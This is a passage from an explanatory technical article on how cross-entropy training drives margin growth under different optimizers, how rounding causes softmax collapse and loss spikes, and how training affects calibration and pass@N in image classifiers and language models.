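Among the losses that Nacson and colleagues analyse, those with exponential tails shrink the gap fastest for a fixed step size, at the 1/log t rate given above. With a lighter tail such as e^(−m²), the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√(log t). Nacson and colleagues find this surprising and offer no intuitive reason for it.

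A large part of the slowness comes from the shrinking gradient. If each step divides the gradient by the current loss, with a step size that falls as 1/√t, the gap for a linear model with exponential loss shrinks as log t/√t, which is far faster. Nacson and colleagues also trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with normalized steps. After 7,800 steps, the test error was 6.9%, against 9.9% with ordinary steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because normalized steps can also fit the training data faster.

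### What carries over to deep networks

Soudry and colleagues also prove the theorem for more than two classes. For almost all separable data sets, each class's weights again grow like log t, and their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that put the labelled class's logit at least 1 above every rival's. This lead over the highest rival differs from the margin as defined earlier by at most the logarithm of the number of rivals, which becomes negligible as margins grow.

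For deep networks, the best-understood case is a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies every logit by c^k for some fixed k. A network built from layers of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) is homogeneous if it has no bias terms and no connections that skip layers, and k is then the number of layers. As in the linear case, scaling up the weights doesn't change any classification. For these networks, the normalized margin is the smallest margin divided by the k-th power of the weights' length.

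Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from the moment when the total training loss falls below log 2. Since any mistake costs at least log 2, the network must by then classify every training example correctly. The normalized margin itself can dip after this point, so they track a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is

log(1/L) / ‖θ‖^k,

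where θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss summed over the examples. It differs from the true normalized margin by at most log N/‖θ‖^k for N examples, a difference that vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li split each movement of the weights into a change of length and a change of direction. They prove that the smoothed margin never decreases and that it rises whenever the direction changes. For ReLU networks, the proof covers training in infinitely small steps. The length of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/k), so the margins themselves grow like log t at any depth.

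The result about direction is weaker for deep networks than for linear models. Any direction that the weights approach meets the KKT conditions for maximizing the normalized margin, but the problem is not convex, so meeting them does not guarantee the largest margin, even among nearby directions. Vardi compares this to showing that a search ended where the gradient is zero without showing that it found a minimum.

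In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Lyu and Li saw the normalized margin of convolutional networks rise slowly over 10,000 epochs with a constant step size. When they instead increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin rose several times as much. The margin also increased in networks with bias terms, which their theorem does not cover. They also found that longer training had a practical benefit, because larger changes were then needed to push a training or test image across the decision boundary.

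Vardi's survey listed non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since proved similar results for two-class networks that become nearly homogeneous when their weights are large. These include networks with skip connections and with several common smooth alternatives to ReLU. The results apply only once the training loss falls below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. They don't cover normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, or softmax attention, which most Transformers use to combine information from different words. Most language models contain both. Language models also rarely meet the condition of perfect training accuracy, because the preceding text often leaves the next word uncertain.

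## What sets the direction and the limit of margin growth

Gradient descent favours the separator with the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. Other optimizers minimize the same cross-entropy on the same data but approach different separators, so the loss alone does not determine the direction of training. In practice, margins do not grow forever, because rounding errors can interrupt the growth and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can stop it.

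### One loss, several norms

A norm is a measure of size. Steepest descent in a given norm picks, from all steps of the same size, the one that lowers the loss fastest. In the Euclidean norm, this step points along the negative gradient, as in gradient descent. The max-norm of a step is the largest absolute change it makes to any weight, and steepest descent in this norm is called sign descent. A step with a max-norm of 0.01 can change every weight by up to 0.01, and the best such step changes each weight by exactly 0.01, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

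Suppose the training data consist of a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1), and the weights (a, b) of a logistic regression start at zero. Both examples have the margin 2a + b, and the negative gradient always points along (2, 1). Gradient descent therefore moves the weights along (2, 1), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1). Gradient descent's direction has the larger margin relative to Euclidean length (2.24 against 2.12), and sign descent's has the larger margin relative to the max-norm (3 against 2.5). Weights along either direction classify both training examples correctly, and the loss approaches zero as they grow. But weights along (2, 1) classify a new input at (1, −1.5) as positive, while weights along (1, 1) classify it as negative.

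In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that steepest descent in any norm brings the normalized margin in that norm to its largest possible value. The result applies to linear models trained with the exponential loss on separable data with two classes, and it holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough. It depends on the loss having no minimum at finite weights. With squared error, which has one, they found that the end point could depend on the step size.

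*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the rule to cross-entropy with any number of classes. The weights then form a matrix with one row per class, which allows further norms such as the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose the negative gradient for a small weight matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It stretches the direction (1, 1) threefold and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. Gradient descent adds a multiple of this matrix to the weights, and sign descent adds the same amount to all four entries. Spectral descent adds a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stretches both directions equally. Muon, a recent optimizer for large models, applies approximately this operation to a running average of the gradients.

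The optimizer also affects how fast margins grow. Unlike in gradient descent, the step size in sign descent doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so margins need not slow to logarithmic growth. In the two-point example, each sign descent step with a fixed step size of 0.01 adds 0.03 to the margin, which reaches 30 after a thousand steps. Fan and colleagues bound the gap to the best normalized margin for sign and spectral descent. With a suitably decaying step size, their bound shrinks roughly as 1/√t, compared with 1/log t for gradient descent.

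### Adam before and after its constant matters

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the square of that gradient. At each step, it lowers the weight by

η × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small stability constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. As long as a weight's gradient is much larger than ε and changes slowly, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Fan and colleagues proved that Adam with ε = 0 reaches the largest max-norm margin if every step uses the full training set.

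When the gradient falls far below ε, the fraction becomes roughly the gradient divided by ε, and Adam acts like gradient descent with a very large learning rate. Fan and colleagues observed this change on artificial data with five classes and 25 features. With a nonzero ε, the max-norm margin improved until the gradients shrank to about ε and then got worse, while the Euclidean margin started to improve after about 10,000 steps. The change came earlier when ε was larger.

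A rough calculation gives the time at which Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as t^(−a), the weights and margins grow roughly as t^(1−a). The gradients shrink as e^(−m), so they reach ε when the margin m is about log(1/ε). That takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)), the rate that Fan and Szepesvári (2026) proved for a between 1/3 and 1 in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. With a = 1/2, lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ only quadruples the time. When the steps start to resemble gradient descent, the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. The direction of its weights changes more slowly, so it reaches a given Euclidean margin only much later. According to Fan and Szepesvári, this late change can raise or lower accuracy on new data.

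Batch size also affects the direction. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved that Adam with ε = 0 and one example per step reaches the Euclidean solution on data where all the features of an example have the same absolute value, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. One of their data sets consists of four positive examples: (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). The Euclidean solution is proportional to (19, 13, 11, 5), whereas every max-norm solution gives the first two features equal weight. The gradient from a single example is a multiple of its features, so on these data its square is the same for every weight. All the weights therefore share one denominator, and Adam doesn't rescale them individually. With the full batch, Adam squares the gradient after summing over examples,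 and the denominators differ.

One-example Adam behaved differently on other data, reaching the max-norm solution when each example had one large feature and three small ones, and a solution between the usual categories on ten random examples with 50 features. Signum, sign descent with a running average of gradients, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if the average covers enough past steps. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) covers a wider set of norms when training uses small batches of shuffled examples.

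### Deep networks and accuracy on new data

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the optimizer-specific results to deep networks with two classes. Muon favours a margin relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, and Adam with ε = 0 favours the max-norm margin. As with gradient descent, the theorems guarantee only that the limiting direction meets the KKT conditions. They also assume that the direction converges and that the learning rate decays fast enough. For ordinary ReLU networks, they need a further condition that appeared to fail in the experiments.

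Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Signum and Adam the largest max-norm margins. Networks with ordinary ReLU units showed the same pattern. The learning-rate condition seems to matter in practice. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), three-layer networks trained with Adam reached the largest max-norm margin when the learning rate fell as t^(−0.7). When the learning rate stayed constant or fell only as t^(−0.1), the margin was small and decreasing.

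These differences can affect accuracy. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, analysed linear classifiers on data with many classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points around its own centre. They compared full-batch Adam and Muon with a method that rescales the gradient separately for each class, so that the weights for each class end up pointing towards its centre. Adam's weights keep only the signs of the centre's coordinates, which puts them at an average angle of about 37 degrees to the centre, and Muon evens out the singular values of the matrix of centres. If the number of features is large and the noise is equal in all directions, the class-by-class method is more accurate on new data than either. But Adam can be more accurate than the class-by-class method when the variation in the data lines up with the individual features. Rotating the data at random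 restores the original ranking, so no one norm is best for accuracy in general.

### How rounding removes the gradient

In exact arithmetic, the labelled class always receives some gradient, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit from every logit to avoid numbers too large to store. When the model gets an example right, the labelled class then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, and the other classes together contribute e^(−m), where m is the margin. Once m passes about 16.6, the total rounds to 1, and so does the labelled class's probability, p. The loss and the labelled class's gradient, p − 1, are then exactly zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this softmax collapse. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at 5.5 in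 bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, and at 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

The other classes keep their gradients, because the code computes each one directly as a small number instead of subtracting 1 from something close to 1. With logits (9, −9, −9) and class 1 correct, the margin is about 17.3. The true gradients are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for class 1 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others, and they sum to zero. Standard 32-bit code returns zero for class 1 but does not change the other two. Training then keeps pushing the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the right one up.

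Prieto and colleagues studied the consequences for grokking, where a network's accuracy on new data suddenly rises long after it has memorized the training set. Their main task was addition modulo 113, with no weight decay. After the network reached 100% training accuracy, its weight updates lined up strongly with a direction that only scales up the logits. The network stopped improving on new data when softmax collapse set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When the researchers removed the scaling component from each gradient, the network generalized quickly, without the usual delay. On this task, much of the late gradient therefore served only to scale up the logits, and this scaling delayed generalization.

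### Loss spikes after memorization

Softmax collapse can also cause slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the training loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced them to the missing gradient. When the gradients no longer add up to zero across classes, the average of the classes' weight vectors drifts away from the average of the features fed into the last layer, and the features drift away from the average weights. Each drift strengthens the other, and both averages grow exponentially under the conditions of their theorem. Rounding errors, as well as the loss function itself, can therefore make the weights grow rapidly late in training.

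Eventually the margin of some examples falls back below the threshold and their gradient returns. By then, Adam's average of squared gradients is tiny, so Adam divides by a small number and takes a very large step. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, typical updates to the last layer jumped from about 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, as did forcing the gradients to sum to zero, which is good evidence that rounding causes them. The spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, but not with a ResNet18, which seems to learn too quickly for the drift to build up.

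### Where weight decay stops the growth

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of λ times its value. Under ordinary gradient descent, growth stops when this pull balances the push from the loss. For a single positive example with one feature equal to 1, the margin is the weight w, and the two balance when 1/(1 + e^w) = λw. The margin settles at about 3.4 if λ is 0.01 and about 7.2 if λ is 0.0001.

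Adam changes the balance because it rescales the push from the loss but, in the common version called AdamW, not the pull of weight decay. Barron and colleagues derive the resting point as follows. When a weight θ has stopped moving, the running averages equal its current gradient g and the square of g, so

g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

Solving for the size of the gradient gives

|g| = ελ|θ| / (1 − λ|θ|).

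The gradient at rest is therefore proportional to ε if the weights stay about the same size. After memorization, gradients shrink in proportion to e^(−m), and taking logarithms gives

m ≈ log(1/ε),

plus a term that depends on the weights and on λ. For ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is 18.4. The extra term is usually modest. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.01, the full calculation gives 19.8. The learning rate cancels out, so it affects how quickly the margin reaches the resting point but not where that point is.

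Barron and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 31, using code that avoids softmax collapse. With weight decay, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε = 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, close to the values of log(1/ε), which are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. When they set ε to zero, the normalized push never weakened, and the margin rose to about 81, where the gradients became too small to represent as 32-bit numbers. Without weight decay, nothing opposed the push, and margins kept growing past log(1/ε).

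On tasks of this kind, the margin would settle at 18.4 with the usual settings, but standard code runs into softmax collapse shortly before that, at the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. With ε at 10⁻⁷ or more, the margin settles below the threshold, at about 16.1 or lower, and the spikes do not occur.

### Training with a corrected loss

The correction by Barron and colleagues leaves the mathematical definition of cross-entropy unchanged. Their code computes the labelled class's gradient as the negative of the sum of the other classes' gradients, which avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. They compared it with standard code by training small Transformers on half of all the sums modulo 31, with weight decay and ε = 10⁻⁸.

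| Precision of the loss | Threshold for collapse | Standard code: final margin | Standard code: test accuracy | Corrected code: final margin | Corrected code: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 93.3% | 17.9 | 100.0% |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 13.0 | 94.3% | 17.9 | 100.0% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 17.9 | 100.0% | 17.9 | 100.0% |

The accuracy gaps are modest, and the standard runs varied by five to seven percentage points. The effect was much larger without weight decay. In computing a² + b² modulo 97, with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the two versions improved together until test accuracy reached 61%. Around step 1,250, the margin reached the 32-bit threshold and a spike cut the standard version's accuracy to 23%. The corrected version went on to reach 85%. At a margin of 16.6, the loss on an example is already below 10⁻⁷, so training was still useful here after the loss had almost vanished.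 The improvement may not have come from larger logits themselves, since the direction of the weights can also change as training continues.

On a similar task, division modulo 97, Liu and colleagues found that each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. They suggest that the spikes help the network leave a poor solution. Barron and colleagues offer a different explanation for networks that normalize their signals before the last layer and have no weight decay. A spike there enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits, so later steps are smaller relative to the weights, as they would be with a lower learning rate.

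Modular arithmetic has no noise, so a network can push every margin past the threshold. In a language model with 110 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly highly predictable ones such as the end of "example.org". Higher precision did not curb the growth of the logits, whose mean after 100,000 steps was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit one. They attribute this to the very uneven frequencies of words, which can drive the logits up without any rounding error, and say that rounding partly counteracts the growth. Barron and colleagues say that margins as extreme as those in their own experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

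## Overconfidence in classifiers and language models

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Cross-entropy rewards calibration when labels are uncertain, yet many networks trained on it are overconfident. Much of this overconfidence arises because training keeps lowering the loss on examples the network has already fitted, whereas calibration concerns new examples.

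### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top-ranked class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

A finite test set has too few predictions at each exact value of p to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

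ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy of bin b − average confidence of bin b|.

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions that fall into three bins.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 98% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 8 points | 4.0 |

The ECE is 8 percentage points. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals its mean confidence (85%) minus its accuracy (77%).

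A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. If half the labels are positive, a model that always reports 50% has an ECE of zero even though it ignores the input. The measure also depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

### From a perfect training score to overconfidence

If a two-class model has the same confidence c in every prediction, every margin is either m or −m, and the slope of the mean loss with respect to m is c − a, where a is the model's accuracy. On training data that the model has fully fitted, a is 1, so the slope stays negative and the margin keeps growing, as described earlier.

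Suppose the model is right on 90% of new examples. Its average loss on these examples starts to rise once confidence passes 90%, at a margin of about 2.2. But gradient descent uses only the training examples, and more confidence lowers the loss on every one of them. The weights that enlarge the training margins also process new inputs, including the ones the model gets wrong. If the margin grows to 4.6, confidence reaches 99% and the ECE is 9 points. The loss on new examples rises from 0.33 to 0.47, although no answers have changed.

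Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues traced this process in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, the average test loss rose markedly, as in Soudry and colleagues' run. The whole increase came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The network's probabilities became more concentrated on one class in both groups, and the test ECE rose.

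This extra confidence is justified on the training set, where a network that is right on every image and almost certain of each answer is well calibrated. But calibration can overfit, just as accuracy can. *ESD* (2023) shows the ECE of a network trained on cross-entropy approaching zero on the training set while rising on the test set.

Stopping training earlier is only a partial solution, because later epochs can improve accuracy while also adding unwarranted confidence. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the saved copy with the best ECE on validation data, calibration on the test set improved but the error rate was significantly higher.

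### Depth, width and weight decay

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for newer networks. They compared a 5-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a lower error rate (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (16.5% against 4.9%). Across their image and text datasets, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

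They then varied one property at a time:

- **Depth and width.** Adding layers to a ResNet, or adding filters to each layer, could reduce the error rate, but the ECE grew substantially.
- **Batch normalization.** Adding this common kind of normalization layer slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, and it continued to do so well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

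The weight decay results fit the account above, since weight decay limits the growth of the logits. The size results fit it too, because a larger network can fit every training label sooner and can then lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. But Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, and changing a network's depth also changes much else about how it learns.

In one run, they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. Test loss and test error both fell when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. Afterwards, test loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had traded good probability estimates for accuracy. However, the two changes happening together doesn't establish that the extra accuracy required the extra confidence.

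### Temperature scaling

A simple correction is to divide every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, logits of (4, 0) become (2, 0), and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose T by minimizing cross-entropy on held-out validation data, with the network's weights fixed.

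For the ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 12.67% to 0.96% and the test loss from 1.12 to 0.86, while the error rate stayed at 24.9%. A method with a separate scaling factor for each class learned nearly the same factor for all of them and did about as well. Most of the overconfidence on these datasets therefore came from the overall scale of the logits being too large. In a related run, the best temperature rose throughout training, as expected if the scale kept growing.

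The correction uses the same loss that produced the problem. Cross-entropy favours ever larger logits on the training images but smaller ones on 5,000 images outside the training set. The overconfidence therefore depends on which examples the loss is averaged over, as well as on the formula for the loss. Matrix scaling, for example, is an even more flexible correction that applies a full linear transformation to the logits, which takes about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. When fitted to the same 5,000 images, it overfitted them and raised the ECE to 20.1%.

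Mukhoti and colleagues point out that temperature scaling also slightly lowers confidence in correct answers, and that a temperature chosen on one kind of data does not calibrate the model when the data change.

### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Researchers commonly blame overconfidence on overparameterization, meaning that a network has enough parameters to memorize its training labels. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that this can't be the only cause. They studied logistic regression under favourable conditions, where the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*, the features are normally distributed, and there are many more examples (n) than parameters (d). The data are then not separable, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights.

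The fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 50%. When n and d are both large and d/n is small, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by roughly d/n times a constant that depends on the confidence level. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the gap.

The reason lies in how the fitted weights ŵ differ from the true ones. Let θ be the angle between them. Among inputs to which the model gives a probability p, the true frequency of positive labels is the average of

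σ(k × logit(p) + s × Z), with k = cos θ × ‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖ and s = ‖w*‖ sin θ.

Here σ converts a logit into a probability, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and Z is a standard normal random variable. The analysis by Bai and colleagues implies that k is below 1 when d/n is small, so the true logits are on average less extreme than the fitted ones. The term s × Z represents variation in the true logit that the fitted direction does not capture. It also pulls the average towards 50%, because σ flattens at large logits, so a rise in the logit adds less probability than an equal fall removes. For example, if both weight vectors have length 2 and cos θ is 0.9, then when the model reports 90%, it is right only about 85% of the time.

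In simulations with 100 features, the model was overconfident at every ratio tested, from 0.01 to 0.25, and more so at higher ratios. The researchers also ran logistic regression on five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features. The model was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so overconfidence does not require a mismatch between the model and the data.

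The theorem covers only training without weight decay or a similar penalty, and it assumes that the number of features grows with the number of examples. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, standard theory predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. The result also depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for it that made the model slightly underconfident, though only for confidences between about 50% and 51%.

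In this setting, training ends at a minimum, where making the logits larger no longer reduces the loss. The model can still be overconfident on new data because its weights have fitted some of the chance patterns in the training labels. Overconfidence on new data therefore does not by itself show that training was still enlarging the margins when it stopped.

### When low loss produces calibration

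In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when replacing its output values with others cannot reduce its expected loss. Suppose a model gives some inputs a 98% probability of being positive, but only 90% of them are. Replacing 98% with 90% wherever it appears lowers the expected loss on those inputs from 0.41 to 0.33. If the model is already calibrated, no such replacement helps, because cross-entropy is a proper loss. A calibrated model's loss can still be far from the lowest possible.

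A model that cannot carry out the relabelling may stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, two classes are equally common, and a single feature x is uniform between −3 and 1 for the negative class and between −1 and 3 for the positive class. The true probability of the positive class is therefore 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth curve. The best one gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

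A deep network can represent a simple relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect that good training will usually have found any relabelling that lowers the loss, although they offer this as a heuristic and not a theorem about gradient descent. Training can find such a relabelling only if it lowers the training loss. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets exactly, so their training loss did not reliably indicate their loss on new images. When a model trains on massive amounts of data and sees each example only about once, the two losses are nearly equal, so lowering the training loss also removes miscalibration on new data. This would explain why newer image classifiers and language models, trained on the same loss, are often well calibrated.

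### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A base language model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vast collection of text. Its token probabilities are typically well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether its confidence in the meaning of a whole answer is also well calibrated. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence.

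In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that reasoned step by step first were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

The proposed explanation builds on the equivalence described above. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, it could lower its loss by giving its favoured answers less probability. It can do this only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. When it reasons first, it may be unable to do so, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence for language models, but they support the rest of the explanation only with weaker theorems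 and experiments.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a broad 2023 evaluation by Liang and colleagues, in which models prompted to do classification tasks were almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that pretrained models are generally well calibrated, but that later training significantly degrades their calibration.

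That later training often uses losses other than cross-entropy. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, an open model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. Both GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made confidence less reliable. For maths and trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

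Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards maximizes sampled accuracy, which, as explained earlier, favours complete certainty even when labels are uncertain. It can therefore produce more overconfidence than training on cross-entropy. This means overconfidence in a modern chatbot is little evidence about the effects of cross-entropy unless we know which stage of training caused it.

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause overconfidence, especially when the model already knows the material. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether the existing knowledge of Meta's Llama-3-8B covered them, then fine-tuned the model on them. On familiar questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, much as it does in the image networks once there is little accuracy left to gain. On unfamiliar questions,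 accuracy and confidence rose together. But simply removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

The amount of training also affects how well confidence tracks correctness. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that a measure of this sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next over ten epochs of fine-tuning.

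### More training, fewer problems solved

Overconfidence also does harm when a model can try a problem many times and a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can recognize a correct attempt. Pass@N is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among N independent samples. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They trained it with cross-entropy to give the answer directly, without reasoning, and tested it on 500 other problems.

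| After epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Each epoch improved the model's results with one sample but worsened them with 256 or more. A 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with pass@4,000 falling from 84.2% to 65.9%.

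Chen and colleagues explain this with two problems and two models. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 1 on problem 1 and 0 on problem 2, so it solves half the problems regardless of the number of samples. The second model gives each right answer a probability of 0.1, so it solves only 10% with one sample. But its pass@N is 1 − 0.9^N, which passes the first model's 50% at seven samples and reaches 99% at 44. If a model is confident and wrong, further samples mostly repeat the same mistake.

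Their measurements on the MATH test problems fit this explanation. The fine-tuned model gave its most likely answer a higher probability with each epoch, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. The researchers also estimated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty would affect pass@256. Early in the first epoch, a step on problems of any difficulty would raise it, but near the end of that epoch, a step on the easiest problems would lower it. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, extra confidence on easy problems can evidently take probability away from right answers to harder ones.

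### Does cross-entropy maximize one-sample success?

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch of objectives, because they treat minimizing cross-entropy as equivalent to maximizing pass@1 on the training set. The two are equivalent for a single problem, since log p rises whenever p does, and also when the model can give every right answer a probability of 1, which optimizes both measures. They are not equivalent in general, because pass@1 averages the probabilities and cross-entropy averages their logarithms.

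In a slightly softened version of their example, one model gives the right answers to two problems probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, while a second gives each 0.1. The first model has the higher pass@1 (about 50% against 10%), but the second has the lower cross-entropy (2.30 against 3.46) and does better with many samples. Cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on pass@1, equal to e raised to minus the loss.

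The series for log p given earlier makes the relationship exact. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so if each problem has one acceptable answer, the mean cross-entropy over a set of problems is

(1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2)/2 + (1 − pass@3)/3 + …

Cross-entropy therefore rewards success within any number of attempts, with less weight on larger numbers.

This formula also gives a rough estimate of how the loss on the MATH test problems changed. If one interpolates between the pass rates in the table, the terms up to about 4,000 attempts add up to roughly 5.1 after epoch 1 and 6.0 after epoch 4. The remaining terms probably widen the gap, since the model still failed on 37% of problems at 4,000 attempts after epoch 4, compared with 17.5% after epoch 1. So cross-entropy very likely rose on the test problems while it fell on the training problems. If so, the main cause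 was overfitting of the kind seen in image classifiers, and monitoring the test loss would have given a warning.

### A loss for many attempts

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, direct coverage optimization, replaces −log p with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of N samples is right. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

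With N = 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With N = 256, F is about 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01 and 0.00003 when p is 0.05. The push becomes very small once the model is likely to find the answer within 256 attempts, so easy problems add little more to its confidence.

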